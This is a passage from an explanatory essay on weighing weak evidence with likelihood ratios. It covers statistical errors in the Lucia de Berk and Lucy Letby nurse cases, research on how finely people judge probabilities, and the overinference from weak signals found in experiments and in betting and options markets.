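Suppose the teacher would fail to mention James's ability 10% of the time if he were good and 80% of the time if he weren't. The silence has a ratio of 0.125. Even if punctuality has a ratio of 1.2 in his favour, the whole letter has a ratio of 0.15, which would lower the probability that James is good from 50% to 13%. For a tutor who rarely discusses mathematics, the chances of silence might be 90% and 95%, so the letter's ratio would be about 1.14 and would help him slightly.

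The students' own estimates of these probabilities correlated moderately with their ratings (r = 0.43). The difference between teacher and tutor is less certain because it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction.

A weak argument should therefore count against a claim when the person making it knows the facts, wants to persuade and would have used a stronger argument if there were one. If that person knows little, there may be a stronger argument they don't know about. Some people also hold back their best argument to avoid seeming biased, and the auditor can check for that by asking the former employee whether he has anything else.

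### Deaths on one nurse's shifts

Investigators, doctors and courts face all of these problems when deaths on a hospital ward cluster around one nurse's shifts. In a report on such cases for the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the British professional body for statisticians, Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any given health worker is a serial killer at around one in millions. A cluster may be a million times as likely if the nurse is a murderer as if only chance is at work. With prior odds of 1 to 3 million, the probability of murder would still be only 25%.

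The report also warns against treating chance as the only alternative to murder. It describes a cluster of baby deaths in Toronto for which a nurse was suspected until investigators found that new latex parts in feeding tubes and bottles could have caused them. In England, an apparent rise in deaths on a neonatal ward began on the day the ward changed its milk formula supplier. Even in an ordinary month, full-time nurses work more of the morning shifts, when more patients die, so for most of them, more deaths occur while they are on duty than while they are away.

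Such explanations can account for most of the second number even if each is unlikely. Suppose a cluster has one chance in a million of arising by luck on an ordinary ward, but one ward in a hundred has had some unnoticed change that raises that chance to one in ten. The probability of the cluster without murder is then about 1 in 1,000, so an expert who considers only luck overstates the strength of the evidence by a factor of about a thousand.

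#### Lucia de Berk

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk came under investigation after a baby in her care died suddenly. In 2003 a court in The Hague convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts. At her original trial, a court-appointed expert gave a probability of 1 in 342 million that an innocent nurse would have had so many incidents during her shifts.

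A low prior would not have offset that figure. If the prior odds of guilt are one to a million and the ratio really is 342 million, the posterior odds are 342 to 1 in favour of guilt. The ratio was wrong, for at least three reasons.

The first was how people had chosen the incidents. According to *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007), investigators counted events during her shifts and discarded others during someone else's. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) adds that several medical experts said they considered certain incidents inexplicable, and so suspicious, because she had been there.

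An invented example shows how large this effect can be. An innocent nurse works a quarter of the shifts on a ward, and patients collapse equally often whether or not she is there. If doctors judge the collapses without knowing who was on duty, the chance that eight suspicious ones all fall in her shifts is 0.25^8, or 1 in 65,536. Now suppose the doctors know the roster, and call 60% of collapses suspicious when she was present but only 10% when she wasn't. On average, two thirds of the suspicious collapses will then fall in her shifts, and the chance that all eight do is about 1 in 26. If the doctors call a collapse suspicious only when she was there, every suspicious collapse will fall in her shifts whether or not she is guilty, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

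The expert also multiplied the p-values from three wards. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work, but a product of p-values is not itself a p-value. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would get a product of about one in a million.

Finally, the calculation assumed that incidents were equally likely on every nurse's shifts, as Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial* (2010), Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong allowed for variation between nurses and got a probability of about 1 in 49 from the same data. Green and colleagues say it may have been as high as 1 in 25.

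Even if a murderer were certain to have had that many incidents, a probability of 1 in 49 gives a ratio of only 49, which would raise prior odds of 1 in a million to about 1 in 20,000. The prosecution also had medical evidence, chiefly traces of the heart drug digoxin in one baby's body, but other toxicologists later disputed that the baby had died of poisoning. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and a court acquitted de Berk in April 2010.

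Clusters can still be useful evidence, despite the errors in her case. Other doctors first raised concerns about the English doctor Harold Shipman because so many of his patients were dying. Police then found altered wills, falsified medical records and evidence of lethal doses of sedatives, and a jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000. None of that evidence depended on how anyone had counted the deaths. When investigators have to rely on medical judgement, the RSS report recommends keeping experts blind to facts they don't need. For example, a doctor deciding whether a collapse was suspicious needn't know who was on shift.

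#### Lucy Letby

Lucy Letby worked as a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. In two trials, which ended in 2023 and 2024, juries found her guilty of murdering seven babies and trying to kill seven more. She is serving 15 whole-life terms. She maintains her innocence, but her attempts to appeal after both trials failed. The prosecution relied on her presence at the incidents and on medical evidence, including blood tests that its experts interpreted as signs of insulin poisoning.

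The prosecution showed the jury a chart of 25 incidents and 38 nurses in which only Letby was present every time, but it gave no probability like the one in de Berk's case. Gill, who campaigns for a retrial, argues that the chart was misleading because it listed only the incidents she was charged with. He reports that the prosecution dropped one charge early in the trial because she had not been there, and that its main medical expert had identified about 20 other suspicious events that she wasn't charged with. Nobody outside the case knows whether she was present at those events.

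Gill also says that only about five of the 38 nurses worked full time in direct patient care throughout the period. He cites an analysis by the statistician O'Quigley that allows for the missing events. By that analysis, chance alone would give the nurse with the most suspicious events on her shifts about as many as Letby had.

According to Gill, the trial judge refused a defence request for a definition of "suspicious" because the jury had to decide each charge on its own medical evidence. If jurors did so, the chart's flaws need not undermine their verdicts. The flaws would matter more if doctors had used the roster to decide which collapses were suspicious. Without knowing how the doctors decided, an outsider cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for the chart.

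The medical evidence is also disputed. At a February 2025 press conference organised by Letby's lawyers, medical experts said the evidence "doesn't support murder in any of these babies", as The Journal reported in *Commission examining potential miscarriages of justice will look at child killer case*. Her lawyers had just applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC). The CCRC's *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026) explains that it refers a conviction back to the courts if new evidence or argument creates a real possibility that they will not uphold it. The CCRC does not decide guilt or innocence itself.

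Prosecutors decided in January 2026 not to charge Letby in the cases of nine more children, because the cases did not meet their evidential test. An independent prosecutor upheld that decision in August, according to V2 Radio's *Decision not to charge Lucy Letby over alleged harm to more babies* (2026). In September, the judge leading a public inquiry said there had been a "complete failure at all levels" to protect babies at the hospital, as CBS News reported in *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. The inquiry treats the convictions as sound. In November, Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review of her convictions, alleging that the defence had not received information about a prosecution expert, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026).

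The convictions still stood in early December 2026, and the CCRC had not announced a decision. In August, on the CCRC's instructions, the Metropolitan Police began investigating one aspect of the original inquiry. Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence at the trial.

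## How finely people can judge probabilities

When nobody has the records to calculate a likelihood ratio, people judge the evidence by feel. Good thought they could judge it to within a deciban, or even half of one, but his 1979 paper gave no data to support that limit. Cultural Cognition's blog post *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* credits the estimate to Turing and notes that it was based only on the codebreakers' wartime experience.

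One deciban of evidence raises a probability of 50% by 5.7 percentage points, 10% by 2.3 points, and 1% by about a quarter of a point. The round amount on the auditor's invoice provides 0.8 decibans of evidence, which is close to Good's limit. Her colleague, who starts at 50%, might notice a change of four and a half points. The auditor would have to notice the difference between 1% and 1.2%, which seems much harder even though the evidence is the same. Perhaps Good meant only that people can sense when a fact slightly favours a claim, whether or not they can put a number on the resulting probability.

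Later research has mostly studied the numerical probabilities people give. The resolution of these numbers can mean the size of the steps people answer in, how closely one person's repeated answers agree, or whether finer distinctions help to predict what happens. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, someone who answers 37.4% is using very fine steps but may answer 52% to the same question next week, while answering 5% to every question is perfectly consistent but doesn't help to predict which events will happen.

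### The steps people answer in

Most people round their probability estimates. The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 of these forecasts by 1,832 people. Forecasters could enter any whole percentage, but 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. About 19% were exactly 0% or 100%.

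Raising a probability from 50% to 55% takes 0.9 decibans of evidence, but raising it from 5% to 10% takes 3.2. Even whole percentages are too coarse for the auditor, because going from 1% to 2% takes about 3 decibans, nearly four times the evidence a round amount provides.

People who round their answers may perceive finer differences in probability than they think are worth writing down. A round number can also be a guess. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, 2024), answers clustered at 50% even on questions where the correct answer was 80%, and models of people's reasoning fitted better when they allowed for rounding and guessing.

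### How much repeated answers vary

Measuring how much one person's answers vary is difficult because people remember their earlier answers. Kolvoort and colleagues avoided this problem by disguising repeated questions. They described systems in which one cause had two effects, such as an economy in which interest rates might affect retirement savings. They told the same kind of story about five subjects, swapped the two effects, and sometimes asked for the probability that something was absent and subtracted the answer from 100. Each of the 29 participants answered what was logically the same question about 20 times.

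Two answers from the same person differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the type of question. The stories may explain some of that difference, since a person might find a cause more believable in economics than in astronomy.

*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, by Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 323 people answered each question three times, with the repeats undisguised. The questions included how likely a given kind of weather was on a random day in England, and how likely an early general election was. People's answers varied most when they averaged near 50%. Based on the fitted curves, the standard deviation was 17 to 26 points for answers averaging 50%, and 7 to 9 points for those averaging 10%. A rise of 17 to 26 points from 50% is equivalent to 3 to 5 decibans, several times the smallest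 change that Good thought people could perceive.

That doesn't refute Good. People can often tell which of two parcels is heavier without being able to say what either weighs, and they may likewise sense a difference in evidence that is smaller than the random variation in the numbers they give. But if an auditor's judgement of an invoice changes after they notice its round amount, they can't assume that the round amount caused the change.

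Sundh and colleagues explain the variation by supposing that people recall or imagine a few examples and count how many fit. The researchers' estimates imply that people use between three and seven examples per answer. If an auditor recalled five invoices at random from a pile with 1% fraud, she would recall no fraudulent ones 19 times in 20, so she could hardly tell that pile from one with 1.2% fraud.

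Their model also has people adjust the count towards the middle of the scale, because a handful of examples is a poor guide. The average answer is then

(1 − 2d) × p + d

where p is the rate at which examples come to mind and d measures the pull towards 50%. With the experiments' estimates for d, between 0.04 and 0.08, something that comes to mind 1% of the time gets an average answer of 5% to 9%. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) puts the same pull down to errors in recalling examples. On either explanation, unaided estimates of rare events will tend to be too high, and the curves from these experiments are no guide to how much answers vary around 1%.

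### Whether finer forecasts are more accurate

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precision helps by making the tournament forecasts coarser and measuring how much accuracy was lost. They divided the probability scale into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Using three bins is roughly like stating low, moderate or high confidence, and using two is roughly like an analyst saying only "we believe" that something is true. American intelligence agencies use verbal scales with seven bins.

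The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They compared each group's average score on each of 380 questions before and after rounding. These are the median increases in the score:

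| Forecasters | Seven bins, narrower at the ends | Seven equal bins | Three equal bins | Two equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Rounding their forecasts to seven equal bins reduced their accuracy far more than it did for untrained people, whose 0.2% loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Rounding to three bins made even the untrained group less accurate, so they were judging probabilities more finely than low, medium and high.

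The percentages exaggerate the gap between the groups, because superforecasters had low scores to begin with. If an event has probability p and someone forecasts q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the probability. Someone who correctly gives many events a 1% chance scores 0.0099 on average. Rounding those forecasts to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bins, adds 0.0038, an increase of 38%. Rounding a correct 53% to 50% adds only 0.0009 to a score of 0.249, or 0.4%.

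That is why narrow bins at the ends of the scale help. The version in the table, from the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 guidelines, has separate categories for probabilities of 5% or less and 95% or more. It cut the superforecasters' median loss from 10.2% to 1.7% without adding any bins.

The results for low probabilities matter most to someone working with low base rates. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts below about 14%, the superforecasters' scores worsened by a median of 32%. For forecasters as a whole, the median score improved by 0.5%, though the mean worsened by 3.4%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, both the median and the mean improved. So there is little sign that typical forecasters were much more accurate for distinguishing between 1% and 7%, while superforecasters clearly were.

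The study also estimated how many bins each person could use before finer ones made no detectable difference to accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. One hour of training in probabilistic reasoning was associated with about 0.7 more bins, but education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. People who answered more questions also had more bins, partly because a larger record makes smaller losses of accuracy detectable, so 11.3 is not a fixed limit on human judgement.

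Forecasters in the tournament could look up polls, work out base rates and do sums, which may explain how precise their forecasts were. The tournament shows that people can produce useful distinctions of a few points, at least for events a few months away, but it can't show whether they made those distinctions by unaided judgement.

### Small updates and accuracy

Forecasters could also revise their answers as news came in, so researchers could measure how much they changed their minds. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues used over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the same tournament. Their main analysis covered 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates.

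"Small" here means about ten percentage points. The average update was 20 points in the main sample and 11 among superforecasters, who made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 for the others. Raising a probability from 50% to 61% takes about 1.9 decibans of evidence. Superforecasters must have made some smaller updates, but an average of 11 points is no evidence that they could judge a one-point change.

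The size of a person's updates on one half of the questions correlated fairly strongly (0.45) with their Brier scores on the other half, so people who made larger updates tended to do worse. But people who made small updates already had much of their advantage in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than others but improved as the questions went on.

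Noise may also explain part of the pattern. Kolvoort and colleagues found that two answers to the same question can differ by 11 to 14 points with no new information, so some of a typical 20-point update could be random variation. People with less noisy judgements will make smaller updates even if they respond to news the same way as everyone else.

The project assigned training at random, so training gives better evidence about cause. Trained forecasters updated their forecasts by 19 points on average, compared with 22 for untrained forecasters, and were more accurate. The experiment establishes that training caused both differences. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the improvement in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 9% to 55%. That estimate is less secure, because training also taught people to use base rates and combine sources, and either could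 have both improved forecasts and made updates smaller.

The researchers then simulated everyone updating in the same directions but by different amounts. Shrinking every update by up to 30% made the final forecasts as much as 4% less accurate. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% made the forecasts about 0.3% more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues therefore warn against simply telling people to make small updates. An auditor who halves every change of opinion copies good forecasters' small updates but lacks their good first estimates. Whether people systematically react too much or too little to weak evidence is a separate question from how finely they judge probabilities.

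### Why averaging recovers fine distinctions

A noisy judgement can still reflect differences much smaller than its noise. Suppose the auditor's colleague looks at two invoices that are identical except that one has a round amount. His answers average 54.5% for the round one and 50% for the other. Any single answer has a standard deviation of 17 points, the lowest of Sundh and colleagues' figures for judgements near 50%. If he judges each invoice once, he will give the round one the higher probability only 57% of the time. If 25 equally noisy colleagues judge both invoices independently, their averages will be in the right order 83% of the time, rising to 97% with 100 colleagues.

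Averaging n independent judgements partly cancels their errors, which reduces the standard deviation from 17 to 17/√n, but the difference of 4.5 points stays the same.

Real forecasts behave much like this. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that divides forecasting performance into systematic error, useful information and random variation, or noise. According to slides from INSEAD (2023), reducing noise was the most consistent way to improve accuracy in the Good Judgment data, and training worked almost entirely in this way. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

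Rounding the averages to the nearest ten would erase the gain, because 50% and 54.5% would both become 50%. Rounding each answer before averaging loses less information if the answers are widely scattered, because people will still give the round invoice 60% or 70% slightly more often than they give the other one those answers. But if everyone had used the same formula and got 54.5%, every answer would round to 50%, and averaging could not recover the difference.

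Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. If everyone remembers a 1% rate as about 5%, a thousand estimates will average about 5%. Even if shared errors account for only a fifth of the variance in judgements of an invoice, the standard deviation of the average can't fall below 7.6 points, however many people take part.

Averaging one's own repeated judgements helps less than averaging different people's, because one person's errors aren't independent over time. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) review evidence for this in *Noise in Cognition*. When people try to press a key every three seconds, for example, their errors resemble earlier ones over long stretches. Judging an invoice ten times in an afternoon probably gives much less information than ten independent judgements would.

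### The dispute over rounding

Forecasters have argued online about whether rounding can measure the precision of judgement. An earlier test on the tournament data found that superforecasters' forecasts were significantly less accurate when rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, but found no significant loss when they were rounded to the nearest five. Some people took this to mean that even the best forecasters can't make distinctions finer than five points.

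Critics reply that a loss too small to detect can still be a loss. They also doubt that people sort probabilities into a fixed number of bins. Someone torn between 10% and 15% might say 12% because she leans towards the lower figure, and rounding removes that information. Another objection is that rounding 0.4% to 0% turns a small chance into an impossibility, whereas rounding 50.4% to 50% is harmless.

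Rounding has a more basic flaw as a test of precision, because it mixes up precision with overconfidence. Suppose someone forecasts 45% for one set of events and 55% for another, and the events happen 47.5% and 52.5% of the time. Every forecast is 2.5 points too far from 50%. Rounding them all to 50% puts each one 2.5 points off in the other direction, so the expected Brier score doesn't change. The test would show no precision, although the forecaster did tell the two sets apart. In general, if forecasts are evenly spread within a bin, rounding them to its midpoint worsens the Brier score only when the frequency of events rises by more than half a point for each one-point rise in the forecast.

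One proposed alternative is to convert the forecasts to log odds, add random noise and see how much noise it takes to noticeably worsen the score. This avoids sudden jumps at the edges of bins and treats 1% and 0.1% as far apart. But critics point out that two people can give the same number for very different reasons, one after counting the marbles in an urn and the other by guessing.

With the logarithmic score, that objection invalidates the noise test. If x is the natural log of the forecast odds, the penalty is ln(1 + e^−x) when the event happens and ln(1 + e^x) when it doesn't. These penalties differ by x. Adding noise that averages zero leaves the average of x unchanged, so it raises both penalties by the same amount on average. That increase therefore depends only on the forecasts, and shuffling the outcomes wouldn't change it.

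A more direct test is to check whether events given slightly higher probabilities happen more often, but this takes a lot of data. Detecting the difference between rates of 50% and 54.5% takes about 1,900 outcomes at each rate, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 1% and 1.2% takes about 43,000 at each rate.

### Measuring your own resolution

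An auditor can find out how repeatable her judgements are with a few hours' work, even though she won't have 43,000 outcomes for each level of probability she uses. She takes 30 or more old invoices of widely varying risk and hides the suppliers' names and anything that reveals the outcome. She writes down a probability of fraud for each, avoiding 0% and 100% and using decimals if she wants. A few weeks later, a colleague shuffles the invoices, mixes in some new ones and gives them back without her earlier answers. For some invoices, he can ask for the probability that the invoice is honest and subtract it from 100%, as Kolvoort and colleagues did.

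She then converts each answer to decibans with the formula 10 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) and takes the difference between her two answers. Five invented invoices show the method:

| Invoice | First answer | Second answer | Change in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | +3.1 |
| B | 10% | 5% | −3.2 |
| C | 30% | 40% | +1.9 |
| D | 60% | 50% | −1.8 |
| E | 20% | 30% | +2.3 |

To get the standard deviation of a single judgement, she squares the changes, adds them up, divides by twice the number of invoices and takes the square root. The result is 1.8 decibans. If she judges two invoices once each, her answers have to differ by about 2.8 times this, or 5 decibans, before she can be reasonably sure that the difference is more than noise. To tell apart two invoices that differ by 0.8 decibans, she would need about 39 independent judgements of each.

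If the result varies a lot between low and high probabilities, she should calculate it separately for each range. A small standard deviation shows only that she is consistent, so she still needs to compare her answers with what happened.

She can also test whether she responds to a weak pattern, such as round amounts. Her colleague makes two copies of each of 100 invoices, identical except that one is for £4,000 and the other for £4,013, and spreads them over several sessions so that she doesn't see a pair together. With noise of 1.8 decibans per judgement, her average difference between the copies will have a standard error of about 0.25 decibans, which is small enough to detect a response of 0.8 decibans. If the average is close to zero, round amounts aren't affecting her estimates, and she will have to add their weight on paper.

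## How people misjudge weak signals

People's errors in judging weak evidence usually don't average out. When people know which way a piece of evidence points but not how strong it is, they tend to treat weak evidence as stronger than it is, an error economists call overinference. With strong evidence they tend to make the opposite error, underinference. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) provides the fullest evidence, drawn from three experiments and from prices in betting and financial markets.

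### Why people lean towards a middling strength

Augenblick and colleagues define the strength of a signal, S, as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1.2 has a strength of 0.18, and so does a ratio of 1/1.2, which points the other way. Multiplying S by 4.34 converts it to decibans.

Their model separates the direction of a signal from its strength. The auditor knows that a round amount is evidence of fraud. Before judging how strong it is, she assumes that evidence usually has a certain strength, say 2.5 decibans. She then makes a rough estimate for round amounts. She knows that her estimates are right on average and tend to be higher for stronger evidence, but that any one may be well off, so she settles on a figure between her estimate and the usual 2.5.

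Suppose she gives three quarters of the weight to her own estimate and one quarter to 2.5 decibans, the figure she would use for both the round amount and the forged signature if she had no idea how strong either was. For the round amount, which is really worth 0.8 decibans, her judgement will average 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2.5, or about 1.2. For a forged signature worth 10 decibans, it will average about 8.1.

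This can happen even if she doesn't follow Bayes' rule. Augenblick and colleagues prove that anyone who makes estimates of this kind, and always settles on a value between the estimate and the middling value, will on average overinfer from signals below some strength and underinfer from signals above it.

To get a rule they could fit to data, they added an assumption about how strengths and errors vary (both follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The average perceived strength is then

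perceived strength = k × S^β

where β is between 0 and 1. It is the variance of the logarithm of true strengths, divided by that variance plus the variance of the person's errors on the same scale. The more precise her estimates, the closer β is to 1 and the smaller the bias. The constant k depends mostly on the middling strength she leans towards.

### The card experiment

In the first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw two decks of cards, a green one with more spades than diamonds and a purple one with the proportions reversed. A computer picked a deck at random and showed them the suit of one card from it. They then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. Five people were picked for a chance to win a large bonus, and more accurate answers raised that chance.

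The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward. If the green deck has 177 spades and 160 diamonds, and the purple deck the reverse, a spade is 177/160, or about 1.1, times as likely to come from the green deck. Most people can see that a spade favours green, but few can see at once that the probability of green is 52.5%. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, with ratios from about 1.02 to about 20, and each person judged 12 draws.

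Almost everyone changed their estimate in the right direction, and by more for stronger signals, but not by enough more. The best fit was

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

A likelihood ratio of 1.105 has a strength of 0.1. Raising 0.1 to the power 0.76 gives 0.174, and multiplying by 0.88 gives 0.153, which is the strength of a ratio of about 1.17. The rule gives these results for someone who starts at 50%:

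| True likelihood ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct probability | Average answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.105 | 1.17 | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95.2% | 88.3% |

In this design, the correct probability equals the signal's diagnosticity, which is the chance of seeing a spade if the deck is the one with more spades. People overestimated the strength of signals with a diagnosticity below about 0.64, a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and underestimated the strength of signals above it. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong.

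The bias is large relative to a weak signal but small in absolute terms. By this rule, the auditor would treat her ratio of 1.2 as 1.27, raising a base rate of 1% to 1.27% instead of the correct 1.20%. The excess is about a quarter of a deciban, which she could never notice in a single case if her judgements vary by 1.8 decibans, as in the invented test of her consistency.

Rounding could inflate the figures for the very weakest signals, because someone who answers in whole percentages can respond to a correct 50.5% only with 50% or 51%, and 51% doubles the strength of the signal. But rounding can't easily explain why people answered 56% on average when 54.5% was correct, and a later experiment found much the same pattern when people started from 33.3%. A reluctance to leave estimates unchanged doesn't explain the result either, because 96% answered exactly 50% on the few rounds when both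 decks were identical.

If the model is right, people with the least precise estimates should show the most bias. Augenblick and colleagues couldn't observe that precision directly, but people whose responses were more erratic overinferred more from weak signals and underinferred more from strong ones, as did people who scored lower on a short test of careful reasoning. Everyone also showed more bias in the early rounds than in later ones. These are correlations, and carelessness could explain some of them, but they suggest that practice at estimating likelihood ratios would reduce the bias.

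The same participants could also buy signals before guessing. An earlier version of the paper by Augenblick and colleagues reports that participants bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most money. An auditor with the same habit would collect many minor patterns and put off the phone call that could settle the matter.

### Why earlier experiments missed it

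Psychologists had run experiments of this type since the 1960s, usually with coloured chips in bags, and had mostly found the opposite bias. Benjamin reviewed this work in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018) and concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias".

His review lists 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers in which people judged between two possibilities from symmetric signals like the cards. Augenblick and colleagues noticed that whenever people saw a single signal, its diagnosticity was at least 3/5, which is a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5 and strong by the auditor's standards. Earlier researchers had therefore tested almost none of the range in which people overinfer.

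Even at 3/5, the older studies had little chance of detecting the effect. The fitted rule predicts an average answer of 60.9% there, less than a percentage point above the correct figure. If answers vary by 17 points, the low end of what Sundh and colleagues found for judgements near 50%, reliably detecting an error that small would take about 2,800 answers. Augenblick and colleagues also found no consistent bias between 3/5 and 2/3. Above 2/3, their results agree with the older ones.

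Benjamin observed in his review that people underinfer more as diagnosticity rises. This suggests that underinference should shrink, and might reverse, as diagnosticity falls towards one half.

### Other starting points and a familiar task

The first experiment used only even odds, but auditors rarely start there. In a second experiment, another 500 people saw two, three or four decks, one of them green, so the green deck's prior was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The other decks all had the same composition. Each person judged 15 draws, and the bias was larger than in the first experiment. By the rule fitted to this experiment, someone who starts at 25% and sees a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.105 will move to about 29%, but the correct figure is just under 27%.

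Base-rate neglect could also produce these errors, so Augenblick and colleagues estimated it separately. People gave the prior 94% to 98% of its proper weight, depending on the method, and underweighted it only when the signals were stronger. This neglect was much milder than in the studies Benjamin pooled, perhaps because people could see the number of decks. Nobody in either experiment had a prior near 1%, so we don't know whether overinference is larger or smaller at the base rates auditors deal with.

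A third experiment replaced the arithmetic with basketball, which the participants knew from experience. The researchers described moments in a professional game between two unnamed teams to 500 American basketball fans. The fans learned the score, the time left, which team had the ball and the probability that each team would win. They then learned whether the next shot went in, and gave a new probability. They did this for four possessions near the end of each quarter.

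A basket in the first quarter of a basketball game is weak evidence about who will win, and a similar basket late in the fourth is much stronger. One study compared fans' judgements with the correct probabilities, taken from a calculator based on records of past games. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of the weight they deserved. They switched from overweighting shots to underweighting them around the third quarter.

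The four rules fitted to these experiments agree on the shape of the bias but not its size. The last three columns show how people would perceive ratios of 1.05, 1.2 and 1.5:

| Task | k | β | Error reverses at | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, symmetric signals | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.8 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| Cards, asymmetric signals | 0.84 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.66 |
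| Cards, varied priors | 0.89 | 0.61 | 2.1 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Basketball | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.32 |

The second row comes from rounds of the first experiment in which one deck had similar numbers of spades and diamonds and the other did not. The auditor's pattern is similarly asymmetric, so she might perceive her 1.2 as nearly 1.4.

Basketball fans would have judged a ratio of 1.2 almost correctly and underinferred from 1.5, which people in the card experiments overestimated. The middling strength that people lean towards evidently depends on the task. Fans may lean towards a lower value than people looking at unfamiliar decks of cards because they have watched thousands of baskets, most of which barely affected the result. This is a guess, since the experiments didn't measure what the fans expected. If it is right, what counts as "weak" in this research varies with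 the task, and 1.8 is not a general boundary between overinference and underinference.

### Betting and financial markets

Experiments like these involve small stakes and invented situations, so Augenblick and colleagues also studied people betting their own money. Because nobody knows the correct probability at each moment of a real match, they compared the size of a probability's movements with the amount of uncertainty they removed.

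Total movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the result is known. If people update correctly, total movement will on average equal the total fall in uncertainty.

For example, suppose a team starts a match with a 50% chance of winning, and the half-time score should move that to either 60% or 40%. The square of this first change is 0.01. From 60%, the probability later rises to 100% six times in ten and falls to 0% four times in ten, which adds an average squared change of 0.24. The total is 0.25, which equals the uncertainty at the start. People who overreact and go to 70% or 30% have to reverse more of their movement later, so their total averages 0.29. If they go only to 55% or 45%, it averages 0.245. Average movement above the initial uncertainty is therefore a sign of overreaction,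 and movement below it is a sign of underreaction.

The sports data cover about 260,000 events from 2006 to 2014 on Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other. In all five sports (soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football), prices moved too much early in the game, when news is weak, and too little towards the end. If people updated correctly, a regression of price movement on the fall in uncertainty would have an intercept of zero and a slope of 1. All five intercepts were above zero, and the slopes ran from 0.81 for basketball to 0.95 for ice hockey. A typical intercept was about as much movement as a price makes when it rises three percentage points and falls back again, which leaves uncertainty unchanged.

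Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, showed the same pattern. An option's value depends on the index's level on a fixed date, its expiry, so option prices imply probabilities for different ranges of the index. Augenblick and colleagues followed these probabilities over the last 100 trading days before each of 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. Prices moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry and too little after that. The slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk.

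This evidence is less direct than the experiments because a price is not one person's belief, the time left is only a stand-in for the strength of the news, and other errors, including base-rate neglect, also make prices move too much. But traders who always overreacted would have moved prices too much until the end. The switch from too much movement to too little is harder to explain without something like the model, and it occurred among people with strong reasons to be accurate. In basketball betting, it came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment switched.

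### When people move too little

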